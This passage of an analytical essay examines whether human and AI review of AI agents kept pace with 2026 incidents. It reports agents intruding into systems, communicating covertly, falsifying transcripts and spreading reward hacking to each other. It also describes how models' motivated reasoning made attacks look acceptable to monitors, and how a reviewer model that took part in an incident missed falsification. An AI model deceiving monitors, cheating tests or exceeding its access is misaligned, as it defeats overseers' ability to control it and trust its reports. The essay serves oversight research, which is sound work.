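The owner of the affected system therefore learned of the intrusion about seven months late. No sampling rate would have helped, because reviewers can only sample records they know about.

UK AISI discovered its own incident much faster, but the agents still had three days to act. The activity ran from 25 to 28 July, when security staff noticed unusual data leaving the network, according to the institute's technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026).

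The Hugging Face agents also moved quickly. They set up their main means of communication on the evening of 8 July, more than 50 were using it within a few hours, and the attack escalated on the 11th. Daily reviews would have given reviewers about two chances to notice the problem before then, whereas a weekly review could easily have fallen outside that period.

Reading a random sample of transcripts might have been enough. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 and 50 of them were communicating on the first night, a sample of 300 transcripts would have had a 53 per cent chance of including at least one of theirs. But someone would have had to read all 300 extremely long transcripts overnight and recognise what they showed.

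Delay matters more when agents learn from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads through a shared record of work, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When agents were given a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent if they had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the rest.

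Rejecting a cheat did not fully undo the harm. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. The 34 per cent figure is hard to interpret because 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round of one experiment, when they had nothing to copy. The reviewer may have brought cheating back to its usual level without reducing it further. Either way, a company that catches a cheat should probably remove it from the shared record as well as marking it wrong.

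Checks can also come too early. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting an earlier model, Mythos Preview, work as an agent across the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. Some problems arise only during long jobs on a real network, and those conditions are difficult to reproduce in a day. The institute concludes that developers should release models in stages and rely more on monitoring them in use.

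### More records than people can read

The three investigators at OpenAI had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to examine. To read just the transcripts in six days, each investigator would have had to read about 72 a day. They gave much of the work to AI instead, using about $400,000 of computing credit, or roughly $300 per transcript.

After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. At ten minutes each, a person would need more than 750 years of full-time work to review them.

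Random sampling can still measure common faults in a collection of this size, because a sample's precision depends mainly on how many records it contains, not on the size of the collection. If an agent cheats in 5 per cent of its jobs, a few hundred careful checks will show that. But sampling is likely to miss rare disasters. A random sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of including any of Anthropic's four incidents.

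Companies therefore have to search for likely trouble, which leaves many transcripts that the search did not flag, about 472 million in Anthropic's case. If people read 3,000 of these at random and found nothing wrong, they could reasonably conclude that fewer than one in 1,000 contained a problem. That would still allow for more than 400,000 problems. Such a sample would be worth taking because it could reveal a large gap in the search, but it could not show that the search had found everything serious.

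### When AI does the reviewing

AI reviewers can read every transcript, including those no person would get to, and apply the same instructions to the last as to the first. Anthropic's human testers caught only about 5 per cent of dangerous commands after 50 or more approval requests, so even a mediocre AI reviewer might do better at that task.

UK AISI uses an AI monitor to read each agent's reasoning and actions from start to finish. It tested the monitor on cases of cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how many the monitor missed, and treats the monitor's counts as a minimum. NIST's staff confirmed each successful cheat that their AI tool detected, which removes false alarms but does not find the cheats the tool missed.

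These misses can be important. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to search for falsified entries, and it missed falsification by the agent that had set up the main message board. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, and Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. In another case, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and a second AI analyst thought the first might have overstated the problem. The investigators found no sign that either analyst erred deliberately. But such errors all favour the agent under review, so adding more reviewers of the same type may not cancel them out.

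Järviniemi and colleagues describe a likely source of shared errors. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad arguments that its targets were not real. For example, it took a file meant for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such tools. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". A reviewer that finds the same arguments persuasive will approve the attack. Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably not have flagged a similar incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions appear acceptable.

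Planted errors may not reveal this weakness. An AI reviewer might catch 90 per cent of blatant cheats but only 10 per cent of those that come with a plausible excuse. If its owners plant only blatant cheats, they will expect it to catch 90 out of every 100 real ones, but it will catch only 50 if half of the real cheats come with excuses.

Anthropic's large scan found all four known incidents again, and nothing else as serious. This is encouraging, but four incidents make a small test. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The company also knew about these incidents when it set up the scan, so they may have been easier to find than any it did not know about.

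A reviewer model from a different developer might not share the same blind spots, although models that learn from similar text may still make similar mistakes. Evidence from outside the transcript is safer to rely on. UK AISI's security staff saw data leaving the network, and that evidence didn't depend on what the agents had written about their targets. Similarly, a reviewer can check whether a supposedly fictional person has a long public history instead of relying on the agent's argument that he is fictional.

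### Is review keeping up?

The strongest reason for optimism is that people found these incidents and reported them publicly. UK AISI reported its own incident about a week after discovering it, then scanned roughly 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. Anthropic kept searching after its first disclosure and reported what it had missed. OpenAI let outsiders read its agents' unedited reasoning, and twice invited them back when the data proved incomplete.

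Agents have also left plenty of evidence. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which predates the July attacks, includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But none of the agents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR thought routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. The falsified transcripts from July weaken this argument a little, but investigators could still reconstruct most of what happened.

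However, a list of discovered incidents cannot show how many remain undiscovered. Anthropic found its January incident only because it happened to be preparing files for somebody else. UK AISI warns, according to The Decoder, that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more harmful, even if they cheat no more often. As models recognise tests more often, good test results also become less informative, and developers can't fix that by running more of the same tests.

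Outside investigators still depend on the companies they investigate. OpenAI set the dates METR could examine, agreed a list of seven questions, and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and their remit excluded earlier and later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledged considering whether its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. The INF inspectors did not depend on invitations, because the treaty gave them the right to return.

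On balance, reviewers in 2026 were much better at explaining what agents had done than at stopping them in time. Sampling is a reasonable way to supervise agents whose mistakes are common enough to measure and easy to reverse. When an agent can delete shared files, publish code or enter someone else's system, the check has to come before the action takes effect. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted made such a check. He could refuse the code even though he could not see the agent's reasoning and had no say in how the institute ran its test.
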